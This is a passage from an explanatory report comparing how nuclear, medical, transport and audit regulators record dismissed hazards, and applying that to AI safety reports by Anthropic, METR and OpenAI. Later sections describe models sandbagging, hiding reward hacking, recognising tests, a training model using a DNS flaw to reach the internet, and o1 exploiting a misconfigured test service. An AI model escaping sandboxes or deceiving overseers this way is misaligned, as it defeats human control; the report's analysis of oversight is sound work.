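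The department also removed errors in construction, operation and decommissioning from the original list, because it has procedures to prevent them. In February 2014, a drum that Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed with an unsuitable absorbent burst underground, and the site stopped burying waste for almost three years. The accident shows that a procedure is a poor reason to dismiss a hazard unless someone checks that people follow it. It did not contradict the 10,000-year assessment, which covers the period after the site closes.

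#### Reactors

Reactor operators also screen hazards before they calculate risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide 1.200* (2020) endorses an engineering standard under which analysts start with a broad list of external hazards, such as floods, aircraft crashes and avalanches, and document how they screened the list. They can dismiss a hazard if it cannot happen close enough to the plant, if it develops slowly enough for staff to respond, or if another entry already covers it. They can also dismiss one if a deliberately pessimistic estimate puts the resulting chance of core damage below one in a million per year.

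Operators usually keep the full assessment themselves, where inspectors and peer reviewers can examine it. They disclose more when they want to rely on it for a specific purpose. For example, an operator that wants to use risk calculations to decide how long equipment can stay out of service has to explain which sources of risk its model leaves out. Applications for such uses typically include a public table of the hazards screened out, with a code for the reason and a short comment on each. The table might show that the operator dismissed avalanches because the surrounding land is flat.

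### Medicines

Drug companies have to report suspicions about their products even after deciding the suspicions were unfounded. A safety signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a particular harm. It can come from a cluster of patient reports, a clinical trial or a published study.

The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for medicines regulators, covers safety signals in *Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report* (2012), known as E2C(R2). A company lists each signal it was evaluating during the reporting period as new, ongoing or closed. The guideline's model table records when the company detected the signal, its source, the key data, how the company evaluated it, what action the company took in response and, if the signal is closed, the closing date.

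A signal is "closed" when its evaluation is complete, whether the company confirmed a risk or rejected the signal as false. In both cases, the company must describe the evaluation well enough to make the basis for its conclusion clear. The guideline lets companies vary the detail with the signal's medical importance, so a suspected cause of liver failure gets more space than a suspected cause of mild headaches.

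Regulators receive the full report and publish some of the outcomes. In July 2023, the European Medicines Agency announced that its safety committee was reviewing about 150 reports of possible self-injury and suicidal thoughts among people taking a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that includes semaglutide. In April 2024, the committee concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link. It considered large patient studies as well as the individual reports, and asked companies to keep monitoring for new evidence. Doctors who had heard about the suspicion could find out that the committee had rejected it and why.

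The United States gives the public a more complete list but less explanation. A 2007 law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to publish potential signals from its database of adverse event reports every quarter. The FDA later updates the entries, but when it dismisses a signal, it often says only that no action is necessary at this time, based on the available information. Readers can see that the FDA reviewed the signal, but they can't judge its decision.

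*Characterization and Corroboration of Safety Signals Identified from the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Reporting System, 2008-19* (Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues, 2022) followed about 600 of these public signals. The FDA had resolved roughly two-thirds of them, mostly through actions such as label changes. When the researchers looked more closely at two years of signals, they found published studies supporting only about a third of the resulting actions. They could make this comparison because the signals were public. The study did not test whether publishing dismissed signals helps doctors or patients make better decisions, and there seems to be little research on that question.

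European law also varies how often companies report. After a new medicine goes on sale, the standard schedule is a report every six months for two years, then every year for two years, then every three years. Regulators can ask for reports sooner if they are worried.

### Accident investigations

Accident investigators have to explain what happened, which includes ruling out other explanations. US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to publish a report on the facts and circumstances of each accident it investigates. The board's major reports often list excluded causes among their findings, though the law does not require this.

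TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Many witnesses described a streak of light in the sky, and some people believed a missile had hit the aircraft. In *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean, Trans World Airlines Flight 800* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that vapour in the centre fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical short circuit. It also listed the explanations it had ruled out, including a bomb, a missile and an existing structural fault.

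Investigators found traces of explosives on three pieces of wreckage and could not establish where they came from. The board reported this and explained why it still rejected the theory that a bomb or missile had brought down the aircraft. Investigators had recovered about 95% of the aircraft, and none of it showed the damage that a high-energy explosion leaves in metal. If the report had given only the probable cause, readers who learned of the traces elsewhere would have wondered why the board had ignored them.

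The dispute continued after the board published its reasons. In 2013, a group that included former investigators petitioned the board to reconsider, arguing that radar data and witness accounts pointed to an explosion outside the aircraft. The board's rules allow such a petition if someone has new evidence or can show that a finding is wrong. The board reviewed the claims and rejected them in 2014. The petitioners could challenge specific findings, and the board had a procedure for answering them.

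Excluding a cause in an accident report is a narrower claim than dismissing a hazard in a safety case. When the NTSB rules out fatigue, it means only that fatigue did not contribute to that accident. Investigators also have wreckage, recordings and a known outcome, whereas Larkfield has to argue about events that have not happened.

### Automated vehicles

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's report (2019) ruled out several factors, including the car's mechanical condition and impairment of the person supervising it. The supervisor had been looking at her phone. The report also found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

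The safety organisation UL first published the standard *UL 4600* in 2020. It gives developers long lists of topics to consider in a safety case, to help them avoid omitting obvious driving hazards. The lists include road users, weather, sensor faults, machine learning, maintenance and human behaviour. The third edition dates from 2023.

The standard grades its topics by how much freedom the developer has to leave them out:

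- The safety case must address every mandatory topic.
- It must address a required topic unless the topic cannot apply to the vehicle, in which case the developer explains why. A vehicle with no machine learning, for instance, does not need an argument about training data.
- A developer can omit a highly recommended topic if it gives a reason.
- Recommended topics are optional.

An independent assessor checks the safety case against the standard. The assessor can challenge a poor excuse and can notice a missing topic without having to think of it first. People who saw incomplete fault trees had no standard to check them against. If a comparable standard for web agents listed "spends the user's money", Larkfield would have to address the hazard that its workshop overlooked.

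UL 4600 doesn't set a numerical level of acceptable risk or require developers to publish their safety cases. It is voluntary in the United States. No public studies appear to compare vehicles assessed under the standard with others, so the case for it rests on the plausible idea that prompts help people remember things.

Prompts can also encourage people to stop thinking when they reach the end of the list. UL 4600 tells developers to look beyond its examples and to monitor whether the safety case's assumptions hold true on the road. For example, a developer might assume that its vehicles will misidentify a pedestrian less than once in a certain number of miles. If the vehicles exceed that rate, the developer has to revisit the argument even if nobody was hurt.

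### Financial audits

Auditors once gave investors little more than a standard opinion on whether a company's accounts were fair in all material respects. Two companies could receive nearly identical reports even if one audit had been routine and the other had involved months of argument. Regulators have since required auditors to describe some of the difficult parts of the audit in the published report.

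In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) adopted the current form of *AS 3101* in 2017. *AS 3101* requires auditors to report "critical audit matters". A matter qualifies if the auditor communicated it, or had to communicate it, to the company's audit committee, if it concerns material accounts or disclosures, and if it involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. The auditor must identify each matter, explain why it was critical and describe how the audit addressed it, or state that there were none.

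Elsewhere, many auditors follow the international standard *ISA 701*, which took effect in 2016. Under it, they report "key audit matters", the matters that were most significant in the audit. They can leave one out if the law forbids disclosure or, in extremely rare cases, if the harm from publishing it would outweigh the public benefit.

Critical audit matters are usually the areas that received the most work, such as the value of an acquired business, rather than hazards the auditor dismissed. The dismissed candidates stay in the auditor's files, because AS 3101 requires the auditor to document whether each material matter discussed with the audit committee was critical, and the reason. An inspector can therefore check the matters the auditor left out of the report, though investors see only the ones the auditor chose.

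#### Whether investors learned anything

The PCAOB's *Interim Analysis Report* (2020) covers the first year in which auditors of large US companies had to report critical audit matters. Audit reports contained an average of 1.7 of these matters. The requirement added little work, at least for large companies, since auditors spent about 1% of their hours on them.

Most market studies have found little benefit to investors from longer audit reports. *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared companies before and after Britain introduced them in 2013. It found no significant change in investor reactions, audit fees or audit quality. *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) also found no clear market reaction, but found that companies changed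 their own notes on the subjects their auditors had raised.

In *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?*, Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) offer the explanation that investors already knew about most of the risks in the British reports because the companies had disclosed them earlier. If they are right, the studies provide little evidence about the effect of publishing information that outsiders have not seen. Larkfield's reason for dismissing hazard 6 would be new to almost every reader.

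Some of the evidence is positive. *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2019) found signs that financial reporting in Britain improved after the change, without a significant rise in fees. Auditors or companies may have taken more care because they knew that outsiders would read about a problem. Britain changed its rules for audit committees at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the longer audit report contributed.

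Experiments show that the added text affects readers. *Do Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs in the Audit Report Change Nonprofessional Investors' Decision to Invest?* (Christensen, Glover and Wolfe, 2014) reports an experiment in which business school graduates made an investment decision. Those who read about a critical audit matter were more likely than those who saw a standard report to stop considering the company as an investment. They also reacted more strongly than people who read the same information in a note from the company's management. The effect was smaller when the auditor also described how the matter had been resolved.

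*The Informational Value of Key Audit Matters in the Auditor's Report* (Sirois, Bédard and Bera, 2018) used eye tracking to show that readers found the parts of the accounts related to key audit matters sooner and paid more attention to them. When a report contained several key audit matters, however, readers paid less attention to the rest of the accounts. A prominent list of dismissed hazards might similarly distract readers of a safety report from the main hazards, which is a reason to put the list at the back.

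#### Whether disclosure makes auditors easier to sue

Auditors worried that plaintiffs would use the new paragraphs against them, as Larkfield might worry about a customer's lawyer reading its test results. Researchers have tested this concern by giving mock jurors a case in which an auditor missed a serious error.

*Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes* (Brasel, Doxey and colleagues, 2016) found that disclosing a relevant critical audit matter could reduce the blame jurors assigned to the auditor when the error would otherwise have been hard to foresee. Jurors seemed to think investors had been warned. But *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision on Auditor Liability* (Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski, 2016) found that critical audit matter paragraphs could increase auditors' liability when the accounting rules were precise.

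Removing a reported matter can also be risky. In *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Removal and Duration on Jurors' Assessments of Auditor Negligence* (2019), Vinson, Robertson and Cockrell found that jurors judged an auditor more harshly if it had reported the matter in an earlier year and then dropped it. A developer that is ready to close a hazard it reported earlier would be wise to keep the entry and explain why it is closed.

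Participants in these experiments judged invented cases, so the results cannot show how a court would treat an AI hazard that a developer had dismissed. They do suggest that AI developers should not assume disclosure always increases their liability.

#### Evidence against the auditor's own conclusion

Another PCAOB standard, *AS 1215*, covers the working papers, which investors never see. If an auditor finds information that contradicts its final conclusion on a significant issue, it must keep that information in the working papers. It must also record what it did in response and how it resolved any differences in professional judgement, including those within the audit team.

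The audit file has to make sense to an experienced auditor who had no connection with the work. Auditors keep it for seven years. Once they have completed it, they cannot delete anything from it, and anyone who adds a document must record the date, their name and the reason.

At Larkfield, such a rule would cover the engineer who thinks the model may know enough to help with a radiological device. Her objection would stay in the file beside the decision to screen out hazard 6, where a reviewer could read it. Thiokol's engineers made this kind of objection the night before the Challenger launch, but the company's signed recommendation left it out.

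The duty works only if someone inspects the files. In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because former staff had altered completed working papers after obtaining stolen information about which audits the PCAOB would inspect. Private records are easier to falsify than public ones, and these were altered even though the firm had known for years that inspectors would come.

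### The five regimes compared

The last column dates each text, since regulators and standards bodies revise them.

| Field | What authors list | The reason they give | Who reads it | Evidence of its effect | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste repositories | Every process and event that may affect the site | Why the calculation excludes it | The regulator and the public | Some decisions reversed, few overall | WIPP rule applied in September 2026; Yucca Mountain rule current to July 2026 |
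| Medicines | Signals under evaluation in the period, including rejected ones | The basis for confirming or rejecting each | The regulator; the public sees some outcomes | Little on rejected signals | E2C(R2), 2012 |
| Accident investigation | Main causes ruled out, by custom | The analysis behind the finding | The public | Outsiders can petition; no controlled studies | NTSB practice, with examples from 2000 and 2019 |
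| Automated vehicles | Topics from the standard | Why an omitted topic does not apply or matter | An independent assessor | No public studies | UL 4600, third edition, 2023 |
| Financial audit, public report | The most difficult matters | Why each was difficult, and the auditor's response | Investors | Little market reaction; mixed results on liability | AS 3101, 2017; ISA 701, in effect from 2016 |
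| Financial audit, working papers | Contrary evidence, and matters judged not critical | How the auditor resolved or classified them | Inspectors | Some firms have altered files | AS 1215 and AS 3101 |

Only the repository rules require a complete public list with a reason for every exclusion. They apply to a site that must work for 10,000 years, and the operator has had decades to build the list. The audit rules are closest to the view that reviewers should see everything and the public should see a summary.

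### What could carry over to AI

The WIPP list gives each item its own identifier and marks what has changed, so returning readers can go straight to the revised entries. This format would be easy to copy, and Larkfield could use the same columns when it releases its next model.

| No. | Hazard | Ground for dismissal | New information since the last report (invented) | Decision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
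| 6 | Radiological device | Negligible | None | No |
| 8 | Talks an employee into handing over passwords | Negligible | New model persuaded 12 of 200 employees | Yes, now analysed |
| 11 | Obeys hidden instructions | Safeguard | Agent can now post on websites without approval | Yes, reopened |

The row for hazard 6 might be the most useful to question. A new model has arrived, so a reader should ask whether Larkfield looked for new evidence before writing "None". EPA found that the department's entries on natural processes had left out existing data.

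Developers could also adopt the audit rules on contrary evidence without waiting for a law or a standard list of AI hazards. They would need to keep dissenting opinions, stop people from deleting old entries, and record who changed what. They could just as easily adopt the requirement to document candidates left out of the public report. If Larkfield published only its main findings, its reviewer could then still read why each of the other hazards did not qualify.

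As in the medicines schedule, developers could report frequently on a new kind of AI system at first, then less often as evidence accumulates. But a drug's molecule stays the same while doctors learn about it, whereas AI developers often replace or modify a model within months. The schedule would have to restart after each major change, because otherwise the developer would be relying on experience with the earlier system.

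#### A catalogue of hazards

UL 4600 could draw on a century of experience with road traffic, and the Department of Energy could start the WIPP list from nine studies of similar repositories. AI developers have shorter and less settled lists of hazards. A rule requiring them to address "all potential hazards" would be hard to enforce, because neither they nor a regulator could say what belongs on the list.

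A shared list could be useful before it is complete. UL published three editions of its standard in about three years, so developers did not have to wait for a final version. An AI list could begin with hazards that several developers have examined and add others after incidents. Developers would have to explain why they left out any hazard on the list, but they should not be able to claim that a hazard is unimportant because the list does not include it.

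#### A regulator with powers

The EPA can reject evidence, demand a new analysis and refuse to certify a nuclear waste repository. The PCAOB can inspect auditors' working papers. These powers matter most when an operator has dismissed a hazard on weak grounds, because an operator that wants approval has little reason to reopen its own decisions. If an AI developer voluntarily publishes a list of dismissed hazards, outsiders can criticise it, but the developer does not have to answer.

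A large customer could apply some of this pressure by refusing to buy a system until it had seen the reasons for dismissing the relevant hazards. But the customer would probably care most about harm to itself. Larkfield's business customers would ask about leaked passwords and deleted data, and might never ask about the radiological device.

#### A stable technology

WIPP's operator can reasonably use the long geological record of salt to argue that some events are very unlikely. Reactor operators have weather records and long experience with their equipment. AI developers seldom have comparable data about a new model, so if they applied a threshold such as one in a million per year, they would often report an estimate that nobody could check. Their test results would give readers more to check than such an estimate.

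Periodic review also suits slow-moving risks better than fast-moving ones. The Department of Energy had about five years between applications to notice that radiolysis had become important. Larkfield's reason for closing hazard 11 stopped being valid after two months. An annual report could have recorded that up to ten months late, so Larkfield would need to recheck the affected entries before giving the agent any new permission.

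## What AI developers, outside reviewers and laws report now

AI developers publish some of their reasons for dismissing hazards, but the level of detail varies widely, even within one document. None of the main laws on advanced AI appears to require a complete list of dismissed hazards.

### Anthropic's nine risk pathways

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 covers sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic wrote it as practice for a commitment that would apply to more capable models, and knew of no other leading developer that had published a similar document. It called the document a "risk report" instead of a "safety case" because it was describing the level of risk without claiming that the level met a target.

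The nine risk pathways in the report include sabotage of safety research, tampering with future models, escape from the company's control, and sabotage inside other AI companies or governments. According to METR, Anthropic named the factors that reduce the risk on each pathway and estimated how strong each factor was. It also made three claims about Opus 4 that lower the risk on all nine:

- The model is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
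- It can't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, even when someone asks it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

For these nine pathways, readers get close to the highest of the four levels of detail, with a name, a reason and much of the evidence. They get far less on harms other than sabotage. METR notes in one sentence that the report does not aim to cover harms such as politically biased content or help for novices making biological weapons.

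#### Reasons that a reviewer could dispute

Larkfield dismissed hazard 12 (the model underperforms on purpose) after an experiment. Anthropic addressed the same hazard partly by arguing that pretending to be weak would usually reduce a model's opportunities for sabotage, because a model that seems unreliable gets less work and fewer permissions. METR disagreed, arguing that a misaligned model might benefit from misleading researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a more capable successor or a better opportunity.

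Anthropic also said it had trained Opus 4 intensively for reliability, which should make deliberate underperformance difficult. METR objected that the report didn't describe this training. If the training consisted mostly of short tasks, the model could still deliberately underperform on long tasks, which are the ones that matter for sabotage.

Another dispute concerned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic had penalised the hacks it caught, which could have taught the model to hide its cheating. As evidence against this, Anthropic cited the fact that caught hacks in the model's code and mentions of hacking in its written reasoning had fallen at the same rate. It argued that a model learning to hide its cheating would have stopped mentioning it sooner. METR replied that it was not obvious which of the two should fall faster.

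Each of these objections depends on a specific reason that Anthropic published. If Anthropic had written only "we considered reward hacking and found no cause for concern", public readers would have had no specific reasoning to dispute. None of the objections shows that Opus 4 was dangerous, and METR agreed that the risk was very low.

METR also recorded a doubt of its own. Anthropic had said that Opus 4 often makes clear errors on long tasks, but METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if an elaborate system around it generated, say, 1,000 attempts and took a vote. METR didn't treat this as strong evidence of danger, because such systems would be expensive and impractical, and because reliable performance on hour-long tasks would probably still be far below the ability needed for sabotage. If such systems become cheap, a reader will know that the first reason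 has weakened.

### How METR marked the nine pathways

METR rated each of Anthropic's claims on the rigour of the analysis and on the adequacy of the information, and said whether it agreed. "Sufficient" means METR found no issues or only minor ones. "Non-critical" means it found at least one significant issue, but none that seriously affects the conclusion. METR never gave a rating of "critical", which it reserved for issues severe enough to make it disagree.

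| Anthropic's claim | Analysis | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of the nine pathways add little risk | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |
| The other two pathways add little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical | Yes |
| Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly |
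| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly |
| The overall contribution to catastrophic risk is very low | Non-critical | Non-critical | Yes |

The two pathways with lower marks are targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning of future models' training data. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take. METR pointed out that this complexity probably depends on the company's precautions, and that without any, current systems could conceivably manage such sabotage. Because each pathway has its own mark, a reader with little time can go straight to these two.

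However, the rows on pathways alone give too favourable an impression. All nine pathways have a "sufficient" mark for analysis, but two of the three general claims that support them do not. A flaw in one of those claims would weaken several pathways at once, much as the fire at Browns Ferry disabled several cooling systems.

#### Possibilities that METR thought Anthropic had missed

Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not easily be hiding a deceptive motive, because it would have had to work out how to hide it without writing down any of its reasoning. METR thought the model might not need to work this out, because training could teach it not to mention misaligned goals, especially if the training put pressure on its written reasoning. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and said the possibility slightly lowered its confidence in the report's conclusion.

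A model might learn to recognise tests in the same way. Anthropic's case relied heavily on tests of Opus 4's behaviour, which are weaker evidence about ordinary use if the model acts differently when it detects a test. METR considered this a significant issue but was less worried because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

The third omission was minor but would apply to almost any developer. Anthropic's discussion of sabotage of safety research concentrated on how a model might do experiments or coding badly. METR thought it paid too little attention to how a model might steer a team towards less useful work, for example by doing every task well but recommending the wrong projects.

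METR's recommendations would also improve a list of dismissed hazards. METR wanted Anthropic to identify which evidence would change its conclusion if it turned out differently, so that readers would know when to reopen a question. It also suggested that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and share them with reviewers, because finding no concerning incidents is weak evidence if nobody looked very hard.

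### The issues that METR no longer lists

The published review contains nine minor and three significant issues. METR says in a footnote that an earlier version had 17 minor and six significant ones. It adds that some of the 12 published issues were not in earlier versions, so more than 11 of the earlier 23 no longer appear.

METR does not list the issues that disappeared. It says that Anthropic's published report addresses many of them, but readers can't tell which ones led to a change in the report, which ones Anthropic answered privately, and which ones METR decided were mistaken. This matters because anyone can check a missing fact that Anthropic added to the report, but only METR can judge an answer Anthropic gave in a call.

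A few settled issues appear elsewhere in the review. The clearest example is the training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic first called negligible and then reconsidered. The review gives much less detail about a "deceptive AI" persona that early snapshots of the model had shown. METR asked about the persona, what Anthropic had done about it and how well that had worked. The review reports that Anthropic shared evidence in response, but does not describe the evidence or give METR's assessment of it.

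METR can reasonably argue that it was reviewing the final report, and that complaints about a draft the public never saw could confuse readers or seem unfair to a company that had fixed the problem. One line per issue would avoid most of that confusion, for instance "Resolved: the report now explains how Anthropic compared the two models."

METR's review of the later report on Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly better in this respect, because it included at least one doubt that had been settled privately.

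### Anthropic's later reports

Anthropic now writes these reports regularly. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, a team member said the company had just committed to writing similar reports for all future models that advance the frontier.

The speaker also described an argument that the team had expected to use but dropped. Anthropic had written about the idea before, and it comes up often in discussions of safety cases, but the speaker no longer considered it workable. Knowing this could save other developers time or keep them from relying on an argument that Anthropic had found inadequate. A finished report normally contains only the arguments that the team kept, so an appendix on abandoned ones would usefully add to a list of dismissed hazards.

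The 2026 reports covered more subjects, but parts of them gave the public less to check. The February 2026 section on automated research relied on non-public evidence, so what public readers got was closer to a verdict with its main reasons than to a list of hazards with evidence.

### OpenAI's plans for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still working on a framework. The proposals are guidelines for now, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

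thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* outlines the guidelines' headings, which include "Dissents (pre-mortems)" and "Residual risk completeness". In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. This is a good way to find objections, but the team could hold one without recording the hazards it rejected. The outline doesn't specify who has to write a dissent down, whether anyone has to answer it, or who may read it.

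The most likely readers of a safety case are the executives who approve training. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them should be able to veto the training run. The article also says that the managers who run the training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

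Vetoes would help only if the people who hold them hear the objections. The top officials who approved the Challenger launch had not heard the engineers' objections. Written dissents would reduce the risk of this happening more if they reached executives in the engineers' own words than if a manager summarised them first.

OpenAI is more specific about recording what its AI agents do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a recommendation to keep transcripts of agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter. This resembles the rule that stops auditors from deleting anything from a completed file, but it covers the agents' actions rather than the staff's reasons. OpenAI could protect its hazard log in the same way.

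The guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning and do not cover the use of a finished model, either inside the company or by customers. If Larkfield followed them, it would document the training of its next agent, but it would not have to reopen hazard 11 when it let the current agent post on websites.

thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but worries about relying on lists of enumerated risks. He would also count an incident from the moment a model tries to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That would be useful for dismissed hazards. An attempt that fails because of a safeguard still shows that the hazard is real, and that only the safeguard keeps it closed.

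#### The reviews that OpenAI described in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company decides whether a model can move from research to use by employees, and then to release. Each step requires a safety review, in which staff judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group may look at the decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

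A reviewer could answer that question without recording any rejected hazards, so although the post requires somebody to approve each step, it does not clearly require a record of the objections that person set aside. The post and the September guidelines suggest that OpenAI wants its own leaders to hear dissent, but neither document clearly gives outside reviewers or the public a right to see it.

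The post also describes a safeguard that failed. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

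If OpenAI had an internal entry that listed "model reaches the internet during training" as closed because of network isolation, it would have had to reopen that entry after the incident. The new control should have its own entry, with the test behind the 35-second figure and an estimate of how much damage a model could do in that time.

#### Whether staff and outsiders will add what is missing

Outside assessors may fill some of the gaps. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

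- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

Apollo plans two reports, and both will list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers can distinguish them from questions it assessed without finding a problem. Developers could add a similar section to their own reports.

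Dissents also require employees who are willing to write them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had been one of the leaders of its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they tell the company's oversight bodies that staff used to be able to disagree openly, and that the firings have left colleagues unsure where the limits are. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, an empty section for dissents could mean either that nobody had doubts or that nobody dared to express them.

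#### An objection to relying on safety cases at all

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against letting companies deploy a model once they have convinced auditors that it is safe. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to make "unprincipled judgements" under strong pressure to approve, and companies would continue as before, but with the auditors' approval.

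He also objects that a safety case about one deployment leaves out other dangers. For example, someone might steal a company's new training method and use it to build a dangerous model, even if the company never releases one itself. He would prefer direct limits, such as keeping new models out of AI research for their first six months.

A list of dismissed hazards would partly answer the second objection, because readers could see that the developer had placed theft outside the scope, as Larkfield did with hazard 5. It would not answer the first objection, because showing which judgements the auditors had accepted would not make those judgements reliable. The list might also worsen another problem that Westover identifies, that companies have less reason to run revealing tests if a bad result could block a model.

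OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a scheme that would require even less explanation from developers. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published the values for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. If companies reported only a number and a statement that their safeguards are adequate, readers would get a conclusion without the evidence for it, so the scheme's usefulness would depend on how much evidence companies had to show.

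### What the laws require

#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring a record of dismissed hazards. Companies can choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, they compile a list of risks that their model could pose and decide which ones are "systemic", which roughly means severe and large in scale. They must always assess four kinds of risk:

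- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Each company then sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes how the company identified the risks, gives the results of its analysis and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Stating such a condition would have alerted Larkfield's readers to hazard 11.

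The chapter does not explicitly require a company to give a reason for each risk it considered and left out. A good description of how the company identified its risks would probably include some of those reasons, but the company could comply with a brief description that omits them. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most, and the company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

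#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, places its fullest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under that framework and the results. The summary does not have to list each risk they screened out before assessment. These developers must also send the state's emergency services office a separate summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally.

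The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes many hazards from the start. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Larkfield's hazard 7, in which many users' agents make similar trades and disrupt a market, could cost far more than $1 billion and still fall outside the definition.

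In California, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Like METR's redaction tests, these requirements do not cover a hazard that the developer left out from the start.

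New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it too concerns the risks that a developer assessed. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

OpenAI supports both laws and Illinois' SB 315. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists all three as common safeguards that states should converge on. He does not explain what SB 315 would require developers to record, so his endorsement is not evidence that the measure covers dismissed hazards.

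#### A radiological hazard in a real framework

A company can give more detail than these laws require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the European and Californian rules, includes a real counterpart to Larkfield's hazard 6. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical weapons and gives biological tests priority. It explains that a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, specialised equipment and fissile material, all of which are hard to get. OpenAI says it will keep researching nuclear and radiological threats and consulting national security experts, so it has not dismissed these threats altogether.

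The reasons OpenAI gives fit nuclear weapons much better than radiological devices. A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the difficulty of getting fissile material is no protection against it. OpenAI may have other reasons for giving radiological devices a low priority, such as their lower potential death toll, but it does not state them there. Because OpenAI published its reasons, a regulator could notice this gap and ask about it.

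OpenAI also says it documents why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and when that justification might stop holding. Its public framework describes this practice but does not include the justifications for any particular model.

### Whether OpenAI had named the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a way to test how much OpenAI's earlier documents revealed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the event as an unreleased model accessing external systems during internal cyber testing. The hazard to look for in those documents is therefore that a model breaks out of a test and attacks another organisation.

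OpenAI had seen a much milder version two years earlier. Its September 2024 system card for the model o1 described a hacking test in which the target failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured service on the machine running the test, and used it to get the answer, without attacking anyone outside the company. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but noted that the model had gathered more resources than intended when its original goal proved impossible.

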